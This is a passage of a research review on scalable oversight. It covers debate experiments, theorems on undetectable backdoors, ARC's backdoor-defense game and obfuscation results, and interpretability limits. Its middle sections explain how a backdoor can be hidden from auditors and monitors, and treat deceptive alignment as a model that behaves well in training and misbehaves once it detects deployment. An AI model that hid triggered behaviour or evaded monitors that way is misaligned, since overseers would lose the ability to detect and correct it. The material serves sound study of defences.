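| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.541 | 0.575 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.741 | 0.739 |

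Elasky and colleagues count five of the eight as real improvements and conclude that debate helps only judges above a certain level of ability. That level must depend on the task, since gpt-oss-20B gained from debate in mathematics but not in programming. Its gain in mathematics, one of the five, is also doubtful, because consultancy had made the judge worse and debate only brought it back to the 0.750 it scored when it read the solution with no further speeches.

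In the preprint, Elasky and colleagues offered another explanation for the differences. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of summarising them. The judge's own ability to solve the problems did not predict whether debate helped. They warned that five pairings were too few to establish a general rule.

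Even the judges that benefited relied heavily on the critic. In the programming and mathematics pairings for which Elasky and colleagues gave figures, the judge's recall fell sharply when the critic was wrong, for example from 0.875 to 0.466 for Qwen3.5-35B. They suspect that the judge was mostly accepting the critic's verdict without checking it. Rebuttals added no useful information beyond the first critique.

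A commenter who had worked on adversarial debates objected that the setup looked more like a grader with extra assistance than a debate. Elasky and colleagues agreed that the format was not adversarial. This limits what we can learn from the gains about obfuscated arguments, because a judge who defers to an honest critic will reject a false answer even if the critic can't find the flaw, but the same judge would be misled by a critic who lied.

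### A test of prover-estimator debate

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) describe the first end-to-end test of prover-estimator debate, the protocol in which one debater only has to give probabilities for the other's subclaims. They used QuALITY questions and trained two copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a very small language model. Larger models, including gpt-5-mini, stood in for the human who checks the final claim. In line with the theory, Guan and Hou updated the estimator five times as often as the prover.

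Guan and Hou report that the protocol consistently failed to produce truthful reasoning. The debaters either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to ordinary training, which does not reliably find the equilibrium at which honesty may be the best strategy. Resolution's founders had raised the same worry about debate in general.

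The experiment is weak evidence for it. Even before training, the estimator sometimes failed to state a valid probability, and the scoring counted some of these cases as perfect predictions. Guan and Hou say scale alone does not explain the failure, but a model with one billion parameters may be unable to break claims into sensible parts.

Guan and Hou also changed the game by training the estimator to match the larger models' verdicts on the subclaims, rather than scoring it on its consistency. If it gave a false subclaim a probability of 0.9, its penalty was 0.81, the square of its error. This training requires someone who already knows which subclaims are true, and debate is supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

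### Human judges

Two studies from October 2026 tested people as judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 participants. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about ten unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate, and chose again. By design, about half started with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

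Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while consultancy made no significant difference. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy more, from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Among language models acting as judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though the fall could have been due to chance.

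The researchers also let panels of language models discuss their verdicts. When all the judges were the same model, judges in the minority who were right gave up their answer more often than those who were wrong corrected theirs. The opposite happened in more varied panels. So the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie may depend on which models are judging.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to judge debates about short detective stories with known culprits. They rewrote one side's speeches to appeal to common human biases. On average, this moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether or not that side was accusing the real culprit. They had kept only rewrites that swayed at least one language model, so ordinary debates might show a smaller effect.

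### Could these experiments have detected obfuscated arguments?

The studies differ in how closely their questions resemble the ones that caused trouble in 2020.

| Study | Questions | Must nearly every step hold? | What makes a flaw hard to hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues; Arnesen and colleagues | Reading comprehension | Usually not | A quotation can expose a false answer |
| Kenton and colleagues | Competition mathematics | Yes | The critic can rework the whole solution |
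| Wells and colleagues | Easier competition mathematics | Yes | The model could already solve most problems |
| Arcadia Alignment | Programs, puzzles and Lean proofs | Yes | Tests or a proof checker can verify the result |
| Elasky and colleagues | Programs, puzzles and mathematics | Yes | Solutions are short, and one counterexample is enough |
| Guan and Hou | Reading comprehension | Usually not | Anyone who reads the passage can answer |
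| Carro and colleagues | Facts about science and technology | Usually not | Each side has three turns of at most 100 words |
| Liu and colleagues | Detective stories | Sometimes | The evidence fits in a short story |

The mathematics and programming tasks come closest to the physics arguments of 2020. A single mistake can ruin a proof or a program, as it could ruin the arguments about icebergs. But competition solutions, unlike those physics arguments, are short enough for a capable critic to check every step.

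The DeepMind debates also never narrowed to a disputed step. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, so it might still have to solve the problem even after seeing an error. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this removes some of debate's theoretical advantage. The debates' success therefore does not test the recursive argument that the obfuscation problem challenges.

The failures that did appear were cruder than obfuscated arguments, as they often had been in OpenAI's free-form debates. Emphasis, bluffing and presentation swayed judges when a careful reader could have found the truth. Training puts little pressure on a model to find subtle tactics while crude ones work. If developers make judges harder to fool in simple ways, obfuscated arguments could become more common, and experiments with today's judges would not have revealed that risk.

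Developers would also like to use debate on much longer work. Brown-Cohen and Kenton mention attempts at a single task that run to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. Brown-Cohen and Irving earlier gave the example of a code submission that puts all its logic into one enormous function. The code is probably full of bugs, but even its author may not know where they are. No experiment in the table trains debaters on work like this.

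In June 2025, before most of these studies appeared, Irving complained that experiments were too underpowered to detect the problem of obfuscated arguments. He thought researchers had therefore done too little empirical work on its details, and he wanted more human experiments, as well as datasets designed to probe such arguments.

Sample size is part of the reason experiments can miss debate's failures. Suppose only one question in fifty lets a debater hide a flaw. A study with 28 randomly chosen questions would have a 57 per cent chance of including none of them. A study with 1,000 would include about twenty, but even if debate failed on all of those, average accuracy would fall by only two percentage points. A researcher looking for an overall improvement might easily overlook that.

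Barnes replied that she wanted well-informed, well-trained human judges who engage deeply with each debate. She also wanted researchers to ask whether debate finds the right answer with very high reliability, rather than whether it beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin. In her view, showing a significant margin requires many examples, so each one has to be cheap and shallow. Irving agreed and said this high standard had set her experiments apart from some later ones.

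The results so far are modest by Barnes's standard. The individual judges in Carro and colleagues' debate experiment improved significantly but were still wrong about 42 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. OpenAI's target had been an error rate below 10 per cent.

UK AISI lists how to design such human studies as an open problem and invites small trials to improve later work. It cites the OpenAI experiments as an example of what such studies can reveal. Nobody appears to have published a dataset or human study designed specifically to elicit obfuscated arguments, so there is still no good estimate of how often a trained debater could use them to win.

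## What do undetectable backdoors rule out, and what do they leave possible?

Interpretability is another way to supervise a model whose answers people cannot check. It lets researchers look inside the model rather than rely on what it says, as a debate judge must. If they could read any network well enough, they could search it for hidden behaviour before anyone used it.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) proves that a dishonest developer can hide a behaviour in certain models so that no efficient test reveals it, as long as some standard cryptographic problems are hard. The theorem's implications for ordinary trained networks are weaker than they may seem, and it leaves open several kinds of defence that do not involve finding the backdoor in advance.

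### What the theorem says

The paper's example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for screening loan applications. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can change a few bits of any application, such as the last digits of the requested amount, so that the model approves it. The bank's tests on ordinary applications don't reveal the backdoor, because applications with the right changes almost never occur by chance.

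To define "undetectable", Goldwasser and colleagues compare two training procedures. The honest one is whatever the client asked for, and the dishonest one returns a model together with a key. The backdoor is undetectable if no polynomial-time test can tell, without the key, which procedure produced a given model. Every such test must satisfy

|Pr[test flags an honest model] − Pr[test flags a backdoored model]| < 1/n^c

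for every fixed power c, once n is large enough. Here n is the security parameter, which sets how hard the backdoor is to detect. A test that passes 90 per cent of honest models therefore also passes almost exactly 90 per cent of backdoored ones. An auditor can make the test stricter, but it will then reject more honest models too.

How strong the result is depends on what the observer may see:

| | Observer who can only query the model | Observer who can read the weights |
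|---|---|---|
| Information available | The model's answers to any inputs the observer chooses | The architecture, weights, training data and random numbers used in training |
| Models covered | Any model | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain lattice problems are hard, or the planted clique problem is |
| Can someone who has seen triggers make new ones? | No | Yes, after seeing one |

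Much of cryptography depends on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Lattice problems, which involve finding short vectors in a high-dimensional grid, are the basis of encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The planted clique problem is to find a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network. Nobody has proved that any of these problems is hard, but many researchers have tried and failed to solve them efficiently.

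The result for observers who only query the model is very general. They can't find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original give different answers. Reading the weights wouldn't help them find such an input either, but it might reveal that the model has a backdoor. This half of the theorem is a reason to do interpretability research, since no amount of behavioural testing would reveal the backdoor.

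The result for observers who read the weights is the one that threatens interpretability. It is much narrower and covers only two training methods, both of which start from randomly generated features. The dishonest trainer runs the prescribed method on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers, so a client who checks that the right code ran on the right data will miss the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues call this result a "powerful proof-of-concept" and leave open whether it extends to other popular training methods.

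Undetectable backdoors could also hide a classifier's vulnerability to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a model give the wrong answer. Suppose a training method produced classifiers with no adversarial examples. If someone could plant an undetectable backdoor in that method's output, there would be another classifier in which every input had an adversarial example, and no efficient test could tell the two apart. So an auditor who receives a finished classifier may be unable to certify that it is robust, even if it is.

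### From the theorem to interpretability

If the cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient method can examine any network's weights and certify whether it is safe, regardless of who trained it. Such a method would have to work on the networks in the weight-reading result, which the theorem rules out. This supports only part of the claim that interpretability can never show a model to be safe.

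The conclusion is harder to defend for a network that a developer trained honestly, because the theorem concerns a malicious trainer who holds a secret key. In ordinary training, nobody chooses a key or plants a backdoor. Models with undetectable backdoors exist, but the theorem gives no estimate of how often ordinary training would produce one.

The networks in the proof also differ from modern ones, in which developers usually train every layer from random starting weights. That training might disrupt a backdoor hidden in the starting weights, and Goldwasser and colleagues did not establish whether the backdoors they hid from people who can read the weights would survive it. They did prove that a trainer can convert any network into one of similar size that behaves the same and does not change under further gradient descent. A client therefore can't rely on a little extra training to remove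 every backdoor. More recently, *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) has claimed a stronger form of undetectability for deep networks, and it describes rival constructions based on program obfuscation as far from practical.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, studied poisoning attacks, which are closer to ordinary training. The attacker adds examples to the training data that teach the model to misbehave whenever an input satisfies a secret rule. Kaneko proved that if the rule enters training only through the examples' labels, it cannot be both easy for the attacker to install and infeasible for a defender to work out.

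The proof relies on the fact that an attacker installs the rule by teaching it to a model. If this takes 5,000 labelled examples, a defender with 5,000 examples of the same kind can run the same training procedure and get a model that recognises triggers about as well as the attacker's. If the rule is too hard for an efficient algorithm to learn from examples, the attacker's training fails too. Kaneko found this pattern in experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attack and the defender's reconstruction became successful together when the secret was a single position in the input, and both stayed at chance when the secret made the rule cryptographically hard to learn.

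This suggests that the 2022 backdoors are cryptographically strong because the trainer controls something other than the labels, such as the weights or the random numbers. But Kaneko's defender already has thousands of inputs marked as triggers or non-triggers. The result concerns working out a rule from these examples and does not help anyone notice that a model has a backdoor. If a model picked up a hidden behaviour that nobody had planted, there would be no attacker's examples to collect.

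### A model at rest and a model in use

An auditor who inspects a model at rest has only the model, and must decide whether it contains a backdoor. A monitor that watches the model in use also sees each input before the model answers it, and must decide whether that input is a trigger. The monitor's job is easier in one respect, because an attacker must reveal a trigger to exploit the backdoor.

Undetectability in the 2022 theorem is about models at rest. Two years later, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied models in use. All of them had worked at ARC. They defined a game between an attacker and a defender for models that answer each input with 0 or 1:

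1. The attacker chooses an original function f and a probability distribution over inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger, x*, from that distribution.
3. The attacker sees x* and chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class as f. The two functions must give different answers on x*, but may differ on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. A coin flip decides whether the defender receives f with a new random input, or f* with the trigger. The defender must say which.

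The defender can read a full description of the function and see its outputs on random inputs. The attacker knows the defender's method in advance. The class of functions is defendable if the defender wins with high probability against every attacker.

Choosing the trigger at random keeps the attacker from making the two cases look the same. Suppose each function in a class returns 1 on a single special input and 0 on all others. If the attacker knew the trigger before choosing f, they could make it the special input of f and give f* a different special input, picked at random. The defender would then receive either f with a random input or f* with the trigger. In both cases, they would see a function with one special input and, almost certainly, an ordinary input to go with it, so they could only guess which case they were in. The attacker would in effect have removed an existing backdoor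 instead of adding one.

Under the actual rules, the attacker must choose f before the trigger is chosen at random. The trigger is then almost certainly an ordinary input of f, so f* has to make it the special input. The defender can win by rejecting any input on which the function outputs 1. With 20-bit inputs, this raises a false alarm on only about one random input in a million.

### Defenders with unlimited computing power

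How well a defender can do depends mainly on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class of functions, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For example, the class of functions that output 1 for every number above some cutoff and 0 for the rest has a VC dimension of 1. These functions can give a single number either label, but none of them can label the smaller of two numbers 1 and the larger 0. For models that add up 999 weighted yes-or-no inputs and compare the total with a cutoff, the VC dimension is 1,000.

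Christiano and colleagues proved that if a class of functions has VC dimension d and a backdoor changes the output on a fraction ε of inputs, the best possible defender fails with a probability proportional to d × ε, up to the 50 per cent failure rate of guessing. The defender therefore almost always wins when ε is far below 1/d.

Suppose d is 1,000 and the backdoor changes the function's answer on at most one input in a million. The defender ignores the function's answer to the suspicious input and predicts the correct one from the function's answers to about 200,000 random inputs. With a sample of this size, a known prediction method gets at most 0.5 per cent of random inputs wrong. The sample has nearly a one-in-five chance of including an input whose answer the backdoor changed, which could spoil the prediction, so the defender repeats the process with new samples and takes a majority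 vote. If the vote disagrees with the function's actual answer, the defender rejects the input. With enough votes, the defender's overall error is provably at most about 1.5 per cent.

The defence fails if the backdoor may alter one input in a thousand. The attacker can choose 1,000 inputs that the class can label in every possible way, and a distribution that draws only from them. The attacker then labels these inputs at random to get f, and reverses the trigger's label to get f*. The result is also a random labelling, and the defender cannot infer the trigger's original label from the other 999.

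A rarer backdoor is easier for a monitor to catch when it activates, because the monitor already has the triggering input and more normal behaviour to compare the change with. An auditor testing the model offline is less likely to find it, because the tests are less likely to include the trigger.

The guarantee is weak for large neural networks. A network's VC dimension can be at least as large as its number of weights, so for a network with a billion weights the theorem covers only backdoors that alter far fewer than one input in a billion. The prediction method also takes exponential time, so no real monitor could run it in general.

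### Defenders with limited computing power

Christiano and colleagues then asked which classes a polynomial-time defender can protect. They compared this with whether an efficient algorithm can learn the class, meaning that it can find a close approximation to any function in the class from random examples. The answers differ between classes:

| Class of functions | Can an efficient algorithm learn it? | Can an efficient defender protect it? |
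|---|---|---|
| Weighted sums compared with a cutoff | Yes | Yes |
| Random functions with one special case | No | Yes |
| Small decision trees, with uniformly random inputs | Unknown from random examples alone | Yes, in the time it takes to run the tree once |
| Shallow circuits of polynomial size | No, if a certain number-theoretic problem is hard | Unknown |
| All circuits of polynomial size | No, if one-way functions exist | No, if indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist |

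Whenever efficient learning is possible, efficient defence is too. The defender can use the same voting method as before, but replace the slow prediction step with the learning algorithm.

A class of functions can be defended against backdoors even if no efficient algorithm can learn it. To show this, Christiano and colleagues used a collection of random functions that an efficient algorithm can run but cannot learn, and let the attacker change one function's answer to one input. The changed function's description lists that input as a special case, so a defender only has to check whether the input they received matches it. This takes almost no time and requires no understanding of the rest of the function.

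This example is artificial. The proof gives every program access to a shared source of random answers, an idealisation known as the random oracle model. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that ordinary programs can provide a similar example if one-way functions exist. They did not find a natural class that an efficient defender can protect but an efficient algorithm cannot learn.

Decision trees are a more natural example, though the proven advantage there is in speed. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input, and the path of results ends at a leaf that gives the output. The defence rejects any input whose path is unusually long.

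For example, suppose the tree has at most 1,000 leaves, all inputs are equally likely, and the defender rejects any input whose path has 20 or more questions. A random input reaches any particular leaf that deep or deeper with a probability of at most 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million. There are at most 1,000 such leaves, so the defender rejects fewer than one honest input in a thousand.

Now suppose the backdoor alters at most one input in 2^40, or about a trillion. The trigger follows one path through the original tree and another through the backdoored tree, and the two paths lead to different outputs. Any input that matches the trigger on every question along both paths also gets different outputs from the two trees. If the two paths had fewer than 40 questions in total, more than one input in 2^40 would match, and the backdoor would alter too many inputs. The path through the original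 tree almost certainly has fewer than 20 questions, because the trigger was chosen at random. The path through the backdoored tree must then have more than 20, so the defender rejects the input.

This method needs no examples and takes about as long as running the tree once. Algorithms that learn decision trees generally need either many examples or queries to the tree on inputs they choose.

The defence also differs from one based on learning because it examines how the tree reached its answer. ARC's research on mechanistic anomaly detection is based on the same idea. Christiano and colleagues call such defences mechanistic. They hoped to find more but had few examples.

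One obstacle to detection is that a backdoored function can look normal at every step. Thomas Read found a logical formula that differs from a simpler one on exactly one input. On random inputs, every gate in the formula receives each possible combination of signals at least an eighth of the time, so a monitor watching for rare combinations at individual gates would not detect the backdoor. A defender could reveal it by rewriting the formula to contain a part that is almost never true, but would first have to find that rewriting.

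### Indistinguishability obfuscation

For general programs, such rewriting can be infeasible. An indistinguishability obfuscator turns a program into another that behaves identically but is hard to understand. If two programs are the same size and always produce the same outputs, no efficient observer can tell which one was obfuscated. For instance, if one program computes x + x and the other computes 2x, the obfuscated version does not reveal which it came from. Christiano and colleagues cite a 2021 construction by Jain, Lin and Sahai that is secure under well-studied assumptions.

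"Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation" proves that if efficient indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions both exist, no efficient defender can protect the class of all polynomial-size circuits. These are networks of simple logic gates that can represent any efficient computation on inputs of a fixed length. The attacker only has to change a circuit's output on one of the 2^n possible n-bit inputs, and every efficient defender does almost no better than guessing. Obfuscation can hide the fact that the circuit treats one input differently, whereas the description in the earlier example with random functions listed the special case openly.

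A defender with unlimited computing power would win the same game almost every time, because a change to one input in 2^n is far below the threshold set by the VC dimension. The circuit contains evidence of the backdoor, but no efficient method can extract it. Since neural networks can simulate circuits of similar size, the limit also applies to any defence meant to work on every network.

The theorem still allows efficient defences for narrower classes, which might include the networks that training usually produces. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like their obfuscated circuit, but they consider it much more plausible that trained networks are obfuscated in an informal sense. A monitor could then face a similar problem even without cryptography.

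### Backdoors as a model of deceptive alignment

ARC studied backdoors partly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training and badly once it detects that training is over. The original function represents a cooperative model, the backdoored function represents a deceptive one, and the trigger represents an input from which the deceptive model can detect that it is no longer in training. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* acknowledges that the strength of this analogy limits what the results can show.

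The game's main weakness as a model of deception is that the trigger is chosen at random, so the attacker needs a method that works for almost any trigger. A deceptive model's behaviour would instead arise from its architecture and training data, and it might respond only to one particular kind of input. The proofs of successful defence depend on the random choice, so they do not carry over directly to deceptive models.

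Defences based on learning train a new model on the suspicious model's answers, on the assumption that the new one will behave more normally. But if training produced a deceptive model, similar training might produce another. Christiano and colleagues were therefore more interested in mechanistic defences. A monitor that could detect how a model identifies that it is in training might still work if nobody had chosen the trigger at random.

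The analogy is too pessimistic in another respect. The defender in the game receives a finished function, whereas an AI developer has the training data and can watch the whole training process. In the obfuscation proof, a defender with the original secret key could easily identify the trigger. Christiano and colleagues suggest studying games in which the defender knows more about how the attacker built the function. It is an open question whether a training record would be as useful as a key, because nobody knows which part of it, if any, would explain a deceptive model's behaviour.

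### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A client may also be able to make a backdoor harmless without knowing whether it exists. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) suggest having the trainer prove that they ran the agreed procedure, using random numbers supplied by the client. This would deal with the backdoors in the weight-reading result, but only if the client knows what procedure to ask for, so it is less useful when the client is paying for expertise as well as computing power.

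The paper also analyses smoothing, in which the client adds random noise to an input several times and averages the model's answers. If the correct answer changes only gradually between similar inputs, the average stays close to it, while the noise disrupts any small change an attacker made. But an attacker who knows how much noise the client will add can plant a backdoor that responds to larger changes.

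In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) point out a more basic weakness of averaging over nearby inputs. An attacker who cares about one particular input can make the model give wrong answers to everything near it, with no noticeable effect on average accuracy, so the averaged answer is wrong too. They compare a better defence to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there were none.

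Their method develops an idea from the 1980s for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100, so that only the last two digits count, but gives wrong answers on a randomly scattered 15 per cent of inputs. A user wants to know 38 + 47 and suspects that the program may be wrong on that sum. They pick a random number, say 71, and use the program to compute 38 + 71, which is 9 modulo 100, and 47 − 71, which is 76. They then use it to compute 9 + 76 and get 85. The 71s cancel out, so this is the answer to 38 + 47, although the user never ran the program on that sum.

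All three answers are correct about 61 per cent of the time. The user can reduce the chance of a wrong answer to about 1 per cent, without finding out where the program's errors are, by repeating this 101 times with new random numbers and taking the most common result.

Goldwasser and colleagues extended this to machine-learning models. They treat a backdoor as any malicious choice among the functions that are accurate on average, which covers attacks nobody has invented yet. The cleaned model must be accurate and behave essentially as if it had come from a trustworthy source. To be worth using, the cleaning must also require far fewer resources than training a new model.

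The main assumption is about the true answers rather than the model. For one result, the answers must be close to a function, such as a shallow decision tree, that is dominated by a few simple patterns in the inputs. The defender queries the suspect model to find which patterns matter, then estimates their strength from fresh data. The attacker can't hide an important pattern without making the model noticeably inaccurate, so the defender ends up with a clean model.

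Another result requires the true answers to be close to a weighted sum of the input's n measurements. The defender can then clean one answer at a time, even if the attacker chose the input. They pick two other points on a line through that input, each of which, on its own, looks like an ordinary random input, so the suspect model is probably accurate at both. The defender fits a line through the model's two answers, reads off the value at the original input, and takes the median of several such estimates. The number of queries does not depend on n, whereas learning the weighted sum from scratch takes at least on the order of n examples.

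The method loses precision because small errors at the two points grow when the defender extends the line. Suppose a model predicts house prices from 1,000 measurements, and the defender wants every cleaned prediction to be within $1,000 of the right one. The basic guarantee requires the model to be accurate to within five cents on most houses, and true prices to follow the weighted sum just as closely. Goldwasser and colleagues reduced this loss of precision for cases where the noise in the true answers is harmless, and extended the method to polynomials, for which the errors can grow much faster.

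Goldwasser and colleagues make nearly the reverse of the assumptions in ARC's game. Christiano and colleagues let the attacker choose the distribution of inputs but draw the trigger at random, whereas Goldwasser and colleagues let the attacker choose the input but not the distribution or the true answers. ARC's defender can read the model and has to recover what the original function would have answered. The defender in Goldwasser and colleagues' setting can return any generally accurate answer that the attacker could not have influenced. Because this defender only needs to query the model, the method could work even if the weights are unreadable.

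It is much less clear whether cleaning could work on a language model. Goldwasser and colleagues do not know a general condition on the true answers that would make cleaning possible, and they describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could be useful in practice. Nobody has shown that the right answers to open-ended questions are close to a weighted sum, a low-degree polynomial or a shallow decision tree. Without a known structure of this kind, a defender cannot combine a model's answers to random questions into a trustworthy answer to the question they care about.

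## Did hardness results lower the ambitions of interpretability research?

Few interpretability researchers have given a hardness result as their reason for lowering their ambitions. ARC comes closest, but it changed its methods more than its goal. Google DeepMind's interpretability team did lower its ambitions, mainly because of disappointing experiments. An earlier hardness argument had instead given researchers a reason to do more interpretability.

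### Inputs that no tester can produce

Around 2019, Christiano and Evan Hubinger, who worked with him at OpenAI, were considering models that pass every test but misbehave in use. A common remedy is adversarial training, in which a second system searches for inputs that make the model misbehave and developers train the model on them. This works only if the search can produce those inputs.

Suppose a model misbehaves only when it sees the two prime factors of RSA-2048, the 617-digit number from the debate example. The model can recognise the factors by multiplying them, but a tester would have to factor the number to trigger the misbehaviour. If someone published the factors years later, they could appear in the model's input during use. The same problem arises with any condition that is easy to check but hard to satisfy.

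Ordinary testing has limits even without such a condition. Suppose a model passes n independent tests, and every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand. The chance of at least one failure in the next m uses is then

m / (m + n + 1)

After a million tests without a failure, the chance of at least one failure in the next million uses is about 50 per cent. Even this estimate assumes that the uses resemble the tests, which would not hold if the model checks for signs that testing is over and changes its behaviour when it finds them.

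Christiano's way around the problem was to let the tester describe an input without producing it. For any description α, such as "the input contains the factors of RSA-2048",

P(the model misbehaves in use) ≥ P(α) × P(the model misbehaves, given α)

If the factors have a 1 per cent chance of appearing and the model would then have a 90 per cent chance of misbehaving, the overall risk is at least 0.9 per cent. The tester cannot measure the second probability by running the model, because nobody has the input. Instead, the tester has to examine the model's internals to work out what it would do. Hubinger concluded that this approach depended on progress in interpretability.

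The argument is convincing about the limits of behavioural tests if factoring is as hard as cryptographers believe. But it does not establish that ordinary training would produce such a model, or that inspection would succeed where tests fail. Christiano had some reason to hope inspection would succeed, because gradient descent can only make part of a network capable if that part does something during training. A model that could competently carry out a harmful plan would therefore have to use parts that developers can observe working on the training data. This reasoning does not cover deliberately planted backdoors, and the 2022 backdoor theorem later showed that, in some networks, even reading the weights would not reveal one.

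Christiano had already listed interpretability in 2018 as one possible way to prevent rare, catastrophic failures. The argument about untestable inputs therefore strengthened an existing interest in interpretability.

### ARC and the limits of proof

An ambitious use of interpretability would be to turn an understanding of a network into a formal proof about its behaviour. In an experiment supported by ARC, Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others trained a small transformer, the kind of network used in language models, to pick the largest of several numbers. They then wrote different proofs of a lower bound on its accuracy.

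The longest proof checked every possible input and gave the exact accuracy, while the shortest guaranteed only that the accuracy was at least 0 per cent. Between these extremes, proofs that used more of the network's structure gave better guarantees for their length. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) welcomed this evidence that understanding a network makes proofs shorter, but called provable guarantees for large networks "unworkable as a long-term goal".

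ARC's main reason was that a proof must allow for every way in which parts of a network might interact, including ways that have nothing to do with the behaviour in question. Suppose a network favours the right answer by a margin of 3, and 100 small interactions can each raise or lower that margin by 0.1. If their directions are unrelated, they mostly cancel and typically shift the margin by about 1, so the right answer nearly always wins. But a proof that doesn't examine the interactions has to allow for all 100 lowering the margin, by a total of 10, so it can't guarantee that the right answer wins.

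The proof can become far too long if it has to examine the interactions closely enough to rule this out. It is also hard to prove that a system lacks structure. Mathematicians expect each digit to appear equally often in pi, for example, because they know of no pattern that would favour one, but nobody has proved it. ARC gives a similar example from image networks, in which one neuron detects curves and passes its signal to a later curve detector. If researchers have seen no sign that another neuron cancels the signal, they reasonably assume that none does, but a proof would have to rule out every such neuron.

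ARC proposed starting with an estimate that assumes there is no structure, then revising it when someone points some out. It calls the result a heuristic explanation. For a network that picks the largest number, ARC's accuracy estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the lower bounds from proofs were.

ARC compares explanations by how many bits of surprise they leave. In one example, a circuit of logic gates with eight true-or-false inputs outputs "true" for all 256 combinations, although the gates look random at first sight.

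| What the explanation points out | Surprise in the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 256 bits | 256 bits |
| The last gate is an OR, which is true three times in four on random inputs | 1 bit | 106.25 bits | 107.25 bits |
| The NOT gates in the two halves of the circuit also follow a pattern | 16 bits | 91.17 bits | 107.17 bits |
| One half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other | 23 bits | 0 bits | 23 bits |

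The last explanation amounts to a proof, because either a statement or its negation must be true. The two before it make the output less surprising without proving that it is always "true". ARC expects that for many systems nobody will find a better explanation than this weaker kind. For instance, if the circuit computed a good cryptographic hash function, the best available explanation would treat its output as random.

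ARC's case against proofs rests on this experiment and on analogies with unsolved problems in mathematics, not on a theorem about trained networks. ARC was already working on heuristic explanations when it published the post, so the difficulty of proof justified its direction but did not cause a sudden change. ARC's goal was still ambitious, since it wanted to check that a network would not behave dangerously in unforeseen situations.

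Giving up proofs means that a heuristic explanation can be wrong if researchers miss some structure. ARC hopes to reach reliable conclusions by searching thoroughly for such structure. This is a reasonable way to deal with accidental interactions, but the search has to be much better if a model's dangerous behaviour depends on structure that is unusually hard to find.

### Obstacles that ARC shares with interpretability

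ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* considered whether anyone could find good enough explanations efficiently. A model might predict that a smiling face will appear on camera because a person will stand in front of it or because someone will tamper with it. ARC wanted explanations specific enough to tell these cases apart.

ARC was tentatively optimistic that the usual kinds of interpretability would be enough for its plan. If interpretability researchers found a neuron that tracked whether a person was really there, they would have most of the explanation for the prediction. A real model probably represents this in a more complicated way, but researchers would still have to find the representation, so ARC expected obstacles to its plan to have counterparts in interpretability. It considered its own goal less ambitious than that of interpretability in one respect, because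 a computer had to find and use the explanations but nobody had to understand them.

ARC first considered whether an explanation of a model's behaviour could be no larger than the model. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters. If an explanation of one of its behaviours also needed at most 175 billion, a developer might be able to search for the explanation alongside the model during training, using a similar amount of compute for each.

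The Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to simple rules, is a counterexample to this hope. The rules take perhaps 200 bits to write down, but the explanation for a regularity on the grid might involve a particular pattern of 250 cells. Small patterns called gliders, which travel across the grid, can also create correlations between distant cells. But gliders matter only if the grid is large enough for them to appear often by chance, and a random search that examined as many cells as the simulation does would find them about as quickly. ARC therefore conjectured that finding an explanation is no harder than finding and running the model.

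It had neither a strong argument for this in the worst case nor a convincing counterexample. It also identified a related worry that would be more serious and would affect much more than interpretability. If no efficient method can distinguish actions that keep people safe from actions that tamper with the sensors, developers could not train a model to tell them apart, even with perfect labels.

ARC was looking for a decisive solution to alignment, meaning a method with proven properties under clear assumptions about machine learning. It said in advance that if this turned out to be clearly impossible, it should change how it did research, and that this would be a major reason to move towards empirical work. ARC's post does not report such a result, and ARC planned to spend about 30 per cent of its research effort on either finding explanations or arguing that nobody can find them in general.

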